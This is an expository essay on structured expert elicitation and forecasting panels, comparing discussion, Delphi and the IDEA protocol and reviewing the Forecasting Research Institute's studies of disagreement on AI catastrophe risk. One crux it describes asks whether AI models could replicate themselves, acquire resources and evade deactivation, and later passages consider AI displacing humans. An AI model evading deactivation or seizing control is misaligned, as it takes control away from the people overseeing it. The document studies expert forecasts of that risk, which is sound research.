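Few experiments have compared discussion with the other procedures on the same questions. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each procedure. They asked for ten percentages, such as the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it had been 4.1% in 1900.

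The meetings were unstructured, and each group had to agree on its answers. In the nominal groups, members answered alone, discussed the questions round a table and answered alone again, and the researchers took the median. This procedure is similar to the IDEA protocol. Delphi members saw each other's estimates, ranges and written comments between two anonymous rounds. In the prediction markets, members used play money to trade contracts that paid out according to the right answer, and the final price was the group's estimate.

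| Procedure | What members exchanged | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Numbers and written comments | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | Private answers, with a discussion in between | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | Trades, without reasons | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meetings | Talk, ending in an agreed answer | 7.21 |

The differences were not statistically significant. With 11 groups of each kind, the formula in the previous section gives a margin of about 0.84 standard deviations either way, so the study could have missed even a large difference. For three procedures, the researchers could also compare the result with the average of the members' first answers, and only Delphi was significantly better. They couldn't do this for the meetings, where members gave no private first answers.

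Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge. They expected structured procedures to have a larger advantage when members have different information or when some outrank others. Earlier experiments on numerical judgments are weak evidence that structured procedures do better. By Graefe and Armstrong's count, Delphi beat unstructured meetings in three, lost in one and tied in two.

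Members' opinions of the methods were a poor guide to accuracy. They found meetings and nominal groups more cooperative and satisfying than Delphi, though Delphi had the smallest error. However, they were most confident in the answers from Delphi and least confident in those from meetings.

### When the better argument wins

Discussion has a much clearer advantage on problems where a person with the right answer can show that it is right. In 1986, the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleague Alan Ellis called such answers demonstrable and set out the conditions for them. The group must share a system of rules, such as arithmetic or logic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise a right solution, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. When these conditions hold, one member with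 the answer can usually persuade all the others, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

In one well-known example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, and anyone can check that $1.05 and $0.05 differ by a dollar and add up to $1.10. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, had 42 students solve three problems of this kind. After each one, the students read one printed argument from an earlier participant. Those who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer changed their minds in 45% of cases, and nobody who was right changed to a wrong answer.

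The printed arguments did not show how confident their writers had been. In further experiments with groups of adults and of ten-year-olds, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Many of those who changed their minds could then solve new problems of the same kind, so they had understood the argument rather than just given in.

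In a discussion, a confident person can still prevail over someone with a better argument. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong.

*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) separated the effect of reasons from that of bare answers more cleanly than the chat experiments did. In the study, 226 students in 12 groups averaging 19 people first worked alone on the bat-and-ball problem and a logic puzzle. Students in six groups could then talk to their neighbours, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbours' written answers. The right answer spread through the groups that talked, but hardly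 or not at all through the silent ones.

This helps to explain why the Wason selection task misled Girard's students, who saw only each other's answers. Between 10% and 20% of people solve it alone, but in a 1998 experiment that Trouche and colleagues cite, 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to predict how much discussion would help with this task, and even psychologists who study reasoning underestimated the gain.

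Discussion can also help where the proof is less conclusive. In *Thinking together*, a 2026 experiment on recognising fake news, participants judged stories more accurately after a brief group discussion than they did before it or after extra time to think alone. One member may know that a story's source is unreliable or notice a detail that can't be right, and the others can recognise this as a good reason to doubt the story without being certain it is false.

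Experts can't demonstrate that an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is correct, because they lack much of the information and don't share rules for deriving it. But they can check many of the claims behind an estimate. A panel member can show that a colleague has misread a benchmark result or multiplied probabilities wrongly, or that the two of them mean different things by "catastrophe". Discussion should be most useful for finding such problems. Once the panel has corrected them, the remaining disagreement is mostly a difference of judgment, and the most persuasive member may not be the most accurate.

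### Three ways discussion goes wrong

Groups may fail to discuss the information that would help them most. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose the one the researchers had designed to be the best. In other groups, each member had read only part of the information. Together the members still had all of it, but the best candidate's good points were scattered among them, so another candidate looked better to most of them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, and their members mostly discussed information they already had in common.

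This shared-information bias arises partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose that each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows. In a group of four, a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). On a panel of 12, a fact known to everyone has an almost 99% chance, while a fact known to one member still has a 30% chance. A larger panel therefore has more private knowledge to draw on but also more opportunities to talk about what everyone knows. This is a problem for panels of specialists with different knowledge, which in theory have the most to gain from exchanging reasons.

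Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leans, which psychologists call group polarization. In an experiment David Myers and George Bishop published in 1970, high-school students discussed racial issues with others who had similar attitudes. The more prejudiced groups became more prejudiced and the less prejudiced groups less so. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the research in 1986 and found evidence for two causes. People adjust their positions to compare well with others in the group, a form of normative influence. They also hear new arguments, mostly for the side that most members already favour. Isenberg found that the arguments had the larger effect.

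A group can be right to move further in the same direction. The three perfect reasoners who each said 25% based on separate tests should have moved to 75%. The shift is justified if the arguments are new and independent, but not if members are repeating one argument or the organiser has recruited them from one side of a dispute. Navajas and colleagues link polarization to the way their groups moved apart. Averaging several groups removes much of this movement when they drift in different directions. It doesn't help if they all start with the same leaning and drift the same way, as could easily happen if an organiser drew every panel on AI risk from the same professional network.

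Finally, discussion can make people more confident without making them more accurate. This happened in experiments that Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez published in 1995, in which people predicted the results of sports matches and talked to others before making their final predictions alone. Heath and Gonzalez suggested that people who have to explain a choice to someone else build a better case for it, and then find that case convincing. If so, asking experts to defend their forecasts of AI catastrophe could narrow the ranges they give without adding any evidence.

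Gürçay and colleagues did not find a general rise in confidence after their chats. Confidence rose on half of the questions when members earned money for their own accuracy, and on only two of 16 when they earned it for their group's. But the study measured confidence by asking each member how many others in the group would do worse than they would. Everyone in a group can become surer of the answer without expecting to rank higher, so this question could easily miss the effect that Heath and Gonzalez found. A panel's organiser can avoid the problem by asking for lower and upper bounds before and after the discussion, and checking whether the ranges have narrowed more than the new information warrants.

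## Do the laboratory results hold for skilled forecasters and working experts?

Most of the participants so far were students or online workers, and most of their questions had answers that somebody could look up. The organiser of a panel on AI risk asks experts about the future. The closest large test of exchange under those conditions began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament in which five university-based groups forecast world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, built an experiment into its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years.

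### Crowd numbers or a team

Forecasters gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could update their forecasts at any time. The project recruited forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. All of them had a university degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

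In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts (numeric feedback), or to work in teams of up to 25. Team members could post rationales, criticise each other's and share information on a website. Within each arrangement, some people also took a 45-minute course in probability or in thinking through scenarios.

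The project's version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. The table shows scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, averaged over the three kinds of training.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's numbers | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
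| Team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Over the year, people who saw the crowd's numbers were more accurate than people who worked alone, and teams were more accurate than either. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But seeing only the crowd's numbers gave people about two thirds of the teams' advantage over solo forecasters in the first week, a quarter in the middle weeks and a third in the last. Among people without training, team members and people who saw only numbers had the same first-week score.

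The teams therefore did better mainly once events were under way and members had news to share. Early on, when everyone had to rely on general knowledge, most of the improvement came from exchanging numbers. A question about an AI catastrophe by 2100 stays in that early stage for decades.

### What else the teams had

Besides having access to reasons, the teams received extra training in explaining forecasts, giving constructive criticism and keeping up standards of evidence. They saw their team's score on a leader board and encouraged each other. They also updated slightly more often, making 1.5 forecasts per question against 1.3 for the other forecasters. Mellers and colleagues found that the teams' advantage remained after allowing for the timing and number of forecasts, but they couldn't separate the effect of reasons from the effects of training, news or motivation.

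The teams had one disadvantage, because the website did not systematically display members' forecasts, although members could mention them. Working in a team, which included exchanging reasons, still produced better forecasts than seeing a display of the crowd's numbers, so better numeric feedback can't explain the result. The experiment doesn't show how much reasons add when everybody sees the same numbers. The project did not repeat the comparison, because it dropped the crowd's numbers as a separate condition in the second year.

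Team members who posted more comments were more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 in both years. That accounts for only 4% or 5% of the variation in accuracy between members, and keen forecasters probably both comment more and forecast better. The statistical tests treated team members as independent, but the roughly 470 people who worked in teams in the first year may have formed only about 20 teams, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 470 independent forecasters.

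All these scores measure individual accuracy, which can improve even if the team's average estimate doesn't become more accurate. An organiser needs to know whether a team's average estimate is more accurate than that of the same number of people working alone, but the paper compares only individuals.

*Bias, Information, Noise*, a 2021 paper by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, gives some indication. According to a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, it splits forecasting skill into the three components in its title, where noise is variation in forecasts unrelated to the outcome. By the blog's figures, working in teams improved scores about three times as much by reducing noise as by improving information or by reducing bias. Averaging separate forecasts also reduces noise, so an organiser could get much of the same gain without forming teams. Averaging can't remove a shared bias,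 however, and the blog reports that teams did reduce bias on long-range forecasts.

### Putting the best forecasters together

After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, the top 2%, into five teams of 12. They called them superforecasters, a term now commonly used for people with a record of very accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. In the second year, these teams scored 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, while ordinary teams with probability training scored 0.40 and 0.16.

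The superforecasters' lead did not shrink in the second year, as it would have if they had mostly been lucky in the first. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), another paper from the project, also found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time. But no superforecasters worked alone, so it is unclear how much of their success came from talking to each other. They also made more forecasts, 7.8 per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams, though their better first-week scores suggest that frequent updating doesn't fully explain their lead.

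A rival group in the tournament also put its best forecasters together, but didn't tell them their panel was special. Hanea, McBride and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that these panels beat the ordinary ones every year, though not by a statistically significant margin.

### Teams that know when they are right

Teams of ordinary forecasters differ in how much they gain from discussion. In *Wise Teamwork* (2021), Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock attribute the difference to how well members' confidence matches their accuracy. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), the 2021 study found that discussion improved accuracy when the more accurate members were also more confident, and that these members then had more influence on the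 rest. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, introduced an interview about the 2021 paper with a warning that crowds can be overconfident.

Suppose that three forecasters on a team give an event probabilities of 20%, 30% and 80%, and it happens. Their mean is 43%, which has a Brier score of 0.32 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. Now suppose the team's final forecast gives half the weight to the most confident member and a quarter to each of the others. If the most confident member said 80%, the team's forecast is 52.5% and scores 0.23. If that member said 20%, the forecast is 37.5% and scores 0.39. The discussion may sound equally good in both cases. This example applies Pilgrim and Becker's formula, with confidence as the source of unequal influence.

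Experts' confidence is a better guide to which of their own estimates are accurate than to which experts are accurate. Wintle and colleagues asked researchers for a probability with lower and upper bounds. When a person's range was 10 percentage points wider, their best estimate was about 2.4 points further from the truth. But people who generally gave narrow ranges were no more accurate than people who gave wide ones. Hanea and colleagues, in their paper on performance weights, also found no reliable link between a forecaster's average confidence and average accuracy.

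A person's ranges help show which of her own judgments to trust, but they are little help in deciding whom to trust. A team that has forecast many events together could learn how to interpret its members' ranges. A panel that meets once to estimate a single probability of catastrophe has only one range from each member, and the evidence for comparing ranges between people is poor.

### The IDEA protocol on world events

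The rival group in the IARPA tournament used the IDEA protocol, in which people made private estimates before and after a facilitated discussion. *The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, 2012) describes the first year, when seven panels of six to ten people in Australia and the United States answered a few questions a month. Among people who revised their forecasts, the second estimates scored 23% better than the first. This figure excludes people who kept their answers, and it doesn't show how the panels' averages changed.

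The researchers compared the American and Australian panels with an outside benchmark, the unweighted average of forecasts from a separate pool of people. The American panels' scores were 10% better than the benchmark and the Australian panels' were 51% better. The researchers thought the Australian panels' greater diversity might matter, but those panels had also answered different questions. Because the advantage differed so much between the two sets of questions, it is hard to predict how large it would be on a third.

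Over all four years, 150 people made forecasts on 155 questions under the protocol. After the discussion, most had better average scores, and most gave narrower ranges. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that answered twice without talking, so repetition alone might have caused the gains. This is plausible, since people who got no feedback also improved their forecasts in Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment.

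According to the website's records, people who posted more comments between estimates, and those who added or opened more links to news and data, were more accurate but not more confident. Hanea and colleagues suspect that people became more confident from seeing the ranges others had given, not from the conversation. If so, seeing the numbers would have made people surer whether or not they had learnt anything.

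Discussion might also have made the panel's errors more alike, which would make the average less useful. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found in the tournament data that panels lost only a little independence and that better group accuracy made up for it. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, Wintle and colleagues, 2016) reported that the protocol did well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market, although some of the differences were not statistically significant and the study may have been too small to detect others.

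### Experts on the Great Barrier Reef

Tournament forecasters are mostly generalists. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested people closer to their own field. Its 76 participants included marine ecologists, fisheries managers and biosecurity experts, and they estimated quantities such as water temperature, coral disease and the catch of coral trout on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers later compared the answers to 13 questions with the measured values. They randomly divided participants into eight panels, and 58 people completed both rounds by email.

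The accuracy measure was an average logarithmic error, on which 0 is perfect and 0.31 is the worst possible score. In the first round, the typical participant had an error of 0.042 and the typical panel average had an error of 0.032. After discussion, these errors fell to 0.035 and 0.027. Averaging the first answers therefore accounted for at least two thirds of the improvement from a lone expert's first answer to a panel's average after discussion. Individual experts were still less accurate after discussion than panel averages had been before it.

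Participants typically changed their best estimate on only three questions, and 67% of these changes moved them closer to the truth. Panel averages moved closer in only 52% of cases, barely better than chance. Six of the eight panels still reduced their average error, because some improvements were large.

Calibration also improved. Well-calibrated 80% ranges should contain the true value for 80% of questions. The panels' averaged ranges contained it for 69% of the 13 questions at first and 77% after discussion, a difference of one question, and the ranges did not become wider. Like the tournament, the study had no group that answered twice without discussion.

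The comments show where some of the largest corrections came from. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish observers would count per two-minute tow at a particular reef. A participant who had answered 60 noticed his mistake and changed his answer to 0.6. Another had thought the reef was near a different town and changed the answer to 4. The true figure was 0.14. The facilitator also found that ambiguous wording in two questions had caused wide disagreement, and clarified them between rounds.

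These corrections are useful, and showing participants only the median might not have prompted them. But part of the benefit depends on combining the answers with the arithmetic mean, as the researchers did. Panels that report medians have less to gain from finding such mistakes.

The study also gives little support for choosing experts by reputation. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy in the relevant subject, and colleagues had not recommended the most accurate participants. Pooling all 58 participants' judgments gave no better result than a typical panel of five to nine.

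### Predicting which findings will replicate

Wintle and colleagues asked 25 researchers, mostly graduate students and early-career psychologists, to judge whether 25 published findings from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, meaning that the result would hold when the experiment was repeated. Other scientists had already tried to replicate the findings, so the organisers excluded well-publicised cases and told participants who knew an outcome to stay out of the discussion. In panels of five, participants spent about 15 minutes on each finding alone, then about 15 minutes discussing it face to face, before giving a second private estimate.

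Of the 625 probabilities, 254 moved towards the right answer, 121 moved away from it and 250 stayed the same. Those that improved moved by an average of 13 percentage points and those that got worse by 11, so the average estimate ended about three points nearer to the truth. The participants' average error fell by 0.03 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 1, and 20 of the 25 became more accurate.

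People who rated their own expertise lower improved most, and those with higher ratings changed their estimates less. This fits the theory of errors. The written comments suggest that many of them learnt something specific. One participant cut an estimate from 70% to 50% after the panel pointed out that the reported statistics didn't match the sample size.

The panels' combined estimates were on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings, or 84%. Prediction markets on the projects that produced these findings had been right 71% to 86% of the time, and simple surveys without discussion had been right 58% to 86% of the time. The panels therefore roughly matched the best results of independent averaging but did not exceed them. They also had an easier task than some of the earlier forecasters, because the organisers chose only replications large enough to give a reliable answer.

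### Reasons as a sign of skill

Rationales might be useful to an organiser even if they persuade nobody. If accurate forecasters write recognisably different rationales than other forecasters do, the organiser could give the accurate forecasters' estimates more weight without waiting for outcomes, which would come too late in the case of an AI catastrophe.

Wintle and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. Three analysts sorted the participants' written reasons into 24 categories, such as sample size, plausibility or the reputation of the field, and counted how many categories each participant used. Participants who used more categories were more accurate. The count accounted for 17% of the variation in accuracy before discussion and 15% after it, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance.

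The method measured the breadth of participants' comments, not their quality. One participant cited a large effect as a reason to believe a finding and another cited a "HUGE effect size" as a reason to doubt it, but both comments counted towards the same category. The typical answer to the main question was 22 words long, and some accurate participants wrote almost nothing. Breadth may also partly reflect effort, which would improve accuracy by itself.

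More accurate participants more often gave certain kinds of reason, including the size of the effect, the reputation of the field, journal or authors, and private knowledge of how a research group works. They also more often said that a finding lay outside their expertise. Four of the 24 categories passed the usual test of significance, compared with about one expected by chance. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and 25 people are too few to build a weighting scheme on.

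Other signs of skill are at least as promising. In the same study, participants who did better on a short quiz about statistical concepts made more accurate second estimates, with a correlation of about 0.5. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* lists cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness among the main predictors of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. An organiser can measure these before the panel meets.

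### Which AI questions resemble these

Some questions about AI resemble those in the tournament. For example, whether a model will reach a given benchmark score within six months has a clear answer, and relevant news arrives before the deadline. A team that shares reasons and news would probably forecast such a milestone better than people working alone. The corrections from the reef study should apply to an even wider range of AI questions, since experts can misread questions about AI in 2100 as easily as questions about starfish.

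The tournament's questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, and many had a base rate, meaning the frequency of similar events in the past. One was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the rate for such events in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which counted as such an event. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

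A sensible forecast of an unlikely event will sometimes score terribly, so one outcome reveals little about whether the teams' method is good. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, discuss a rule of thumb for one established calibration score. If experts sort events into ten bands of probability, each band should contain enough questions for at least four expected occurrences and four expected non-occurrences. The band centred on 5% then needs 80 questions, and all ten bands together need at least 288. Forecasts of 1% would need 400. Hanea and Nane propose a different score that should need fewer questions, but no score can assess an expert on a single catastrophe that hasn't happened.

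Some panels on AI don't produce forecasts. Participants in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, for example, scored emerging issues, and no later event can show whether their second scores were better than their first.

Experts can also share an error that discussion among themselves would be unlikely to expose. Wintle and colleagues recount a study in which specialists forecast whether five results in preclinical cancer research would replicate. The specialists expected success in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the five replicated. Experiments run by other scientists revealed that the specialists had been too optimistic.

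## What happened when forecasters argued about AI catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies in which people with opposed views on AI risk tried to persuade each other. In the first, 169 people debated many threats to humanity over four months. In the second, 22 people debated only AI for eight weeks. Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, so neither study can show whether argument made these forecasts more accurate, but both recorded how much it changed them.

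### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI and the rest on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on long-run risks in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them.

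The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process, though it reverses the two group sizes. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and forecast again individually. In the last, participants read what another merged group had written and could revise their forecasts once more.

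The organisers offered rewards both for accurate forecasts and for persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had a reason to give their best arguments and explain them to people who disagreed. Few of the experiments in earlier sections gave participants this incentive.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' report on the second study, gives the tournament's median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

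| | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The experts' median figure for extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also gave higher figures for extinction from nuclear war and disease, but the difference was much larger for AI. If you divide each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure, the experts gave an AI catastrophe about a 25% chance of ending in extinction, and the superforecasters about 18%. These ratios are approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. Still, the groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about whether such an event would kill everyone else.

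*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion about AI catastrophe, despite rewards for sharing good arguments.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

The organisers could score forecasts about 2024 after two years, but they could not wait until 2100 to score the longer-range ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Prizes also cannot reward a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive them.

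For the distant questions, the tournament scored people on how well they predicted other people's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring or an intersubjective measure. Participants gave their own forecast and then predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of the experts. They scored better the closer these predictions were to the actual medians. The rationale is that if two groups can't communicate, and each knows that the other is thinking carefully, then working out the true answer is a good way to guess what the other group will say. There is some evidence that people who do well on this measure also forecast short-range events more accurately, but nobody knows whether the same is true of events decades away.

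The truth is not the only thing that both groups can aim at, however. They may also aim at whatever they both already believe. Suppose that everybody has seen a published estimate of 1% for some risk, and that one participant has also done an analysis of her own, which points to 5%. If she thinks the two are equally informative, her best estimate is 3%. To predict the others' average, she reasons that their private analyses will average out near the truth, which she puts at 3%, and that they too will go halfway from there to the published 1%. Her prediction is therefore 2%. In general, if *w* is the weight that her own analysis deserves,

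own forecast = *w* × own analysis + (1 − *w*) × published estimate,

prediction of the others' average = *w*² × own analysis + (1 − *w*²) × published estimate.

Since *w* is less than one, *w*² is smaller still, and the score gives her private analysis less weight than it deserves. This does no harm as long as she keeps her own forecast separate from her prediction of the others'. But if an organiser paid her according to how close her own forecast came to the others', she would do best to conform by changing it from 3% to 2%. Using the scores to decide whose forecasts to trust creates a similar problem, because the best scores go to people who know the common view, and someone who has correctly seen that it is wrong gets no credit for that. The score becomes even less useful if participants can see the group's median before they predict it, since they can copy it.

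Karger and colleagues found that participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, and took this as a sign that people were looking for evidence to confirm their views. But the participant in the example could reason perfectly and still make the same mistake, if her analysis had overstated the risk and the others' average was nearer 1%. Overestimating others' agreement is partly a sensible inference from one's own evidence before people have met, but it is harder to excuse after months of debate.

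### Eight weeks on AI alone

Some readers of the tournament's results objected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts were the wrong ones. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the second study partly to test these objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds. The study ran through April and May 2023, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

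In the tournament, the eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had written good rationales. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organizers recruited them on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and through a wider search.

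The skeptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists on AI risk in three sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast on a larger question. Between calls, they debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. The researchers paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

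The forecasters argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would keep either the human population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
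| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave policy as the reason, because governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously than these three had expected after GPT-4 came out, shortly before the study began. Another cited a better understanding of how often species died out after humans arrived, which may well have come from the debate. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed only to correct a typing error. The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed by five points, but much of this came from the news rather than the debate.

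The groups' forecasts were only a little closer for a catastrophe that left survivors. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%.

### What the best crux was worth

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions chosen for closer study. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated each person's estimate of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, using the fact that the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the person's current estimate.

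One of the best cruxes was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would find that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The researchers illustrate the crux's value with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
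|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the testers find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now. If not, they will disagree less, because Yael will be less worried. To combine the two cases, the researchers put the chance of finding the abilities at about 22%, a compromise between Blake's and Yael's estimates. The expected gap is then roughly 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used to rank cruxes, the reduction is 5.35%, which they convert to 1.2 points.

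Even this point depends on whose probability one uses. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. With Yael's 31.5%, it is still 22.7, because a consistent reasoner can't expect future evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction. If she did, she should move it now. Yael expects the answer to move Blake towards her by less than a hundredth of a point.

The skeptics' low starting estimates limit how far any crux can be expected to move them. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%, because her expected future estimate would then exceed 0.1%. The median skeptic would raise her estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the dangerous abilities, but she gave that finding only a 1% chance, compared with the concerned group's 25%.

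Participants' estimates of how much each crux would change their minds are rough. The researchers asked twice about one crux, whether AI would kill increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said that such events would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than if the events had not happened, perhaps because participants had begun to think about how society would respond. Concerned participants also said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered them because of policy. People seem to be poor judges of what would change their minds. The study asked about each crux separately, so it doesn't show how several surprises together would affect estimates.

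Other answers would push the groups further apart. The concerned group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue their developers' goals, would halve their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would not change theirs. The skeptics' most informative question was also about whether people like themselves would change their minds, specifically whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%.

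Participants also disagreed about what some events would imply about AI risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight lower risk, and four neither. Some argued that only controllable AI could produce so much growth, while others argued that AI capable of producing it could also do great harm.

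### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These were extinction caused by AI, the human population falling by half, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table shows the median chance that at least one of them would happen in each period.

| | Concerned | Skeptics |
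|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each entry is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Over the thousand years, the concerned group gave these outcomes a total chance of about 40%, and the skeptics about 30%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

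Skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Machines might master physical work more slowly than mental work, and it would be hard for them to gain control of resources without doing physical work. Companies or governments might also decide not to deploy the most powerful systems. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% probability, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

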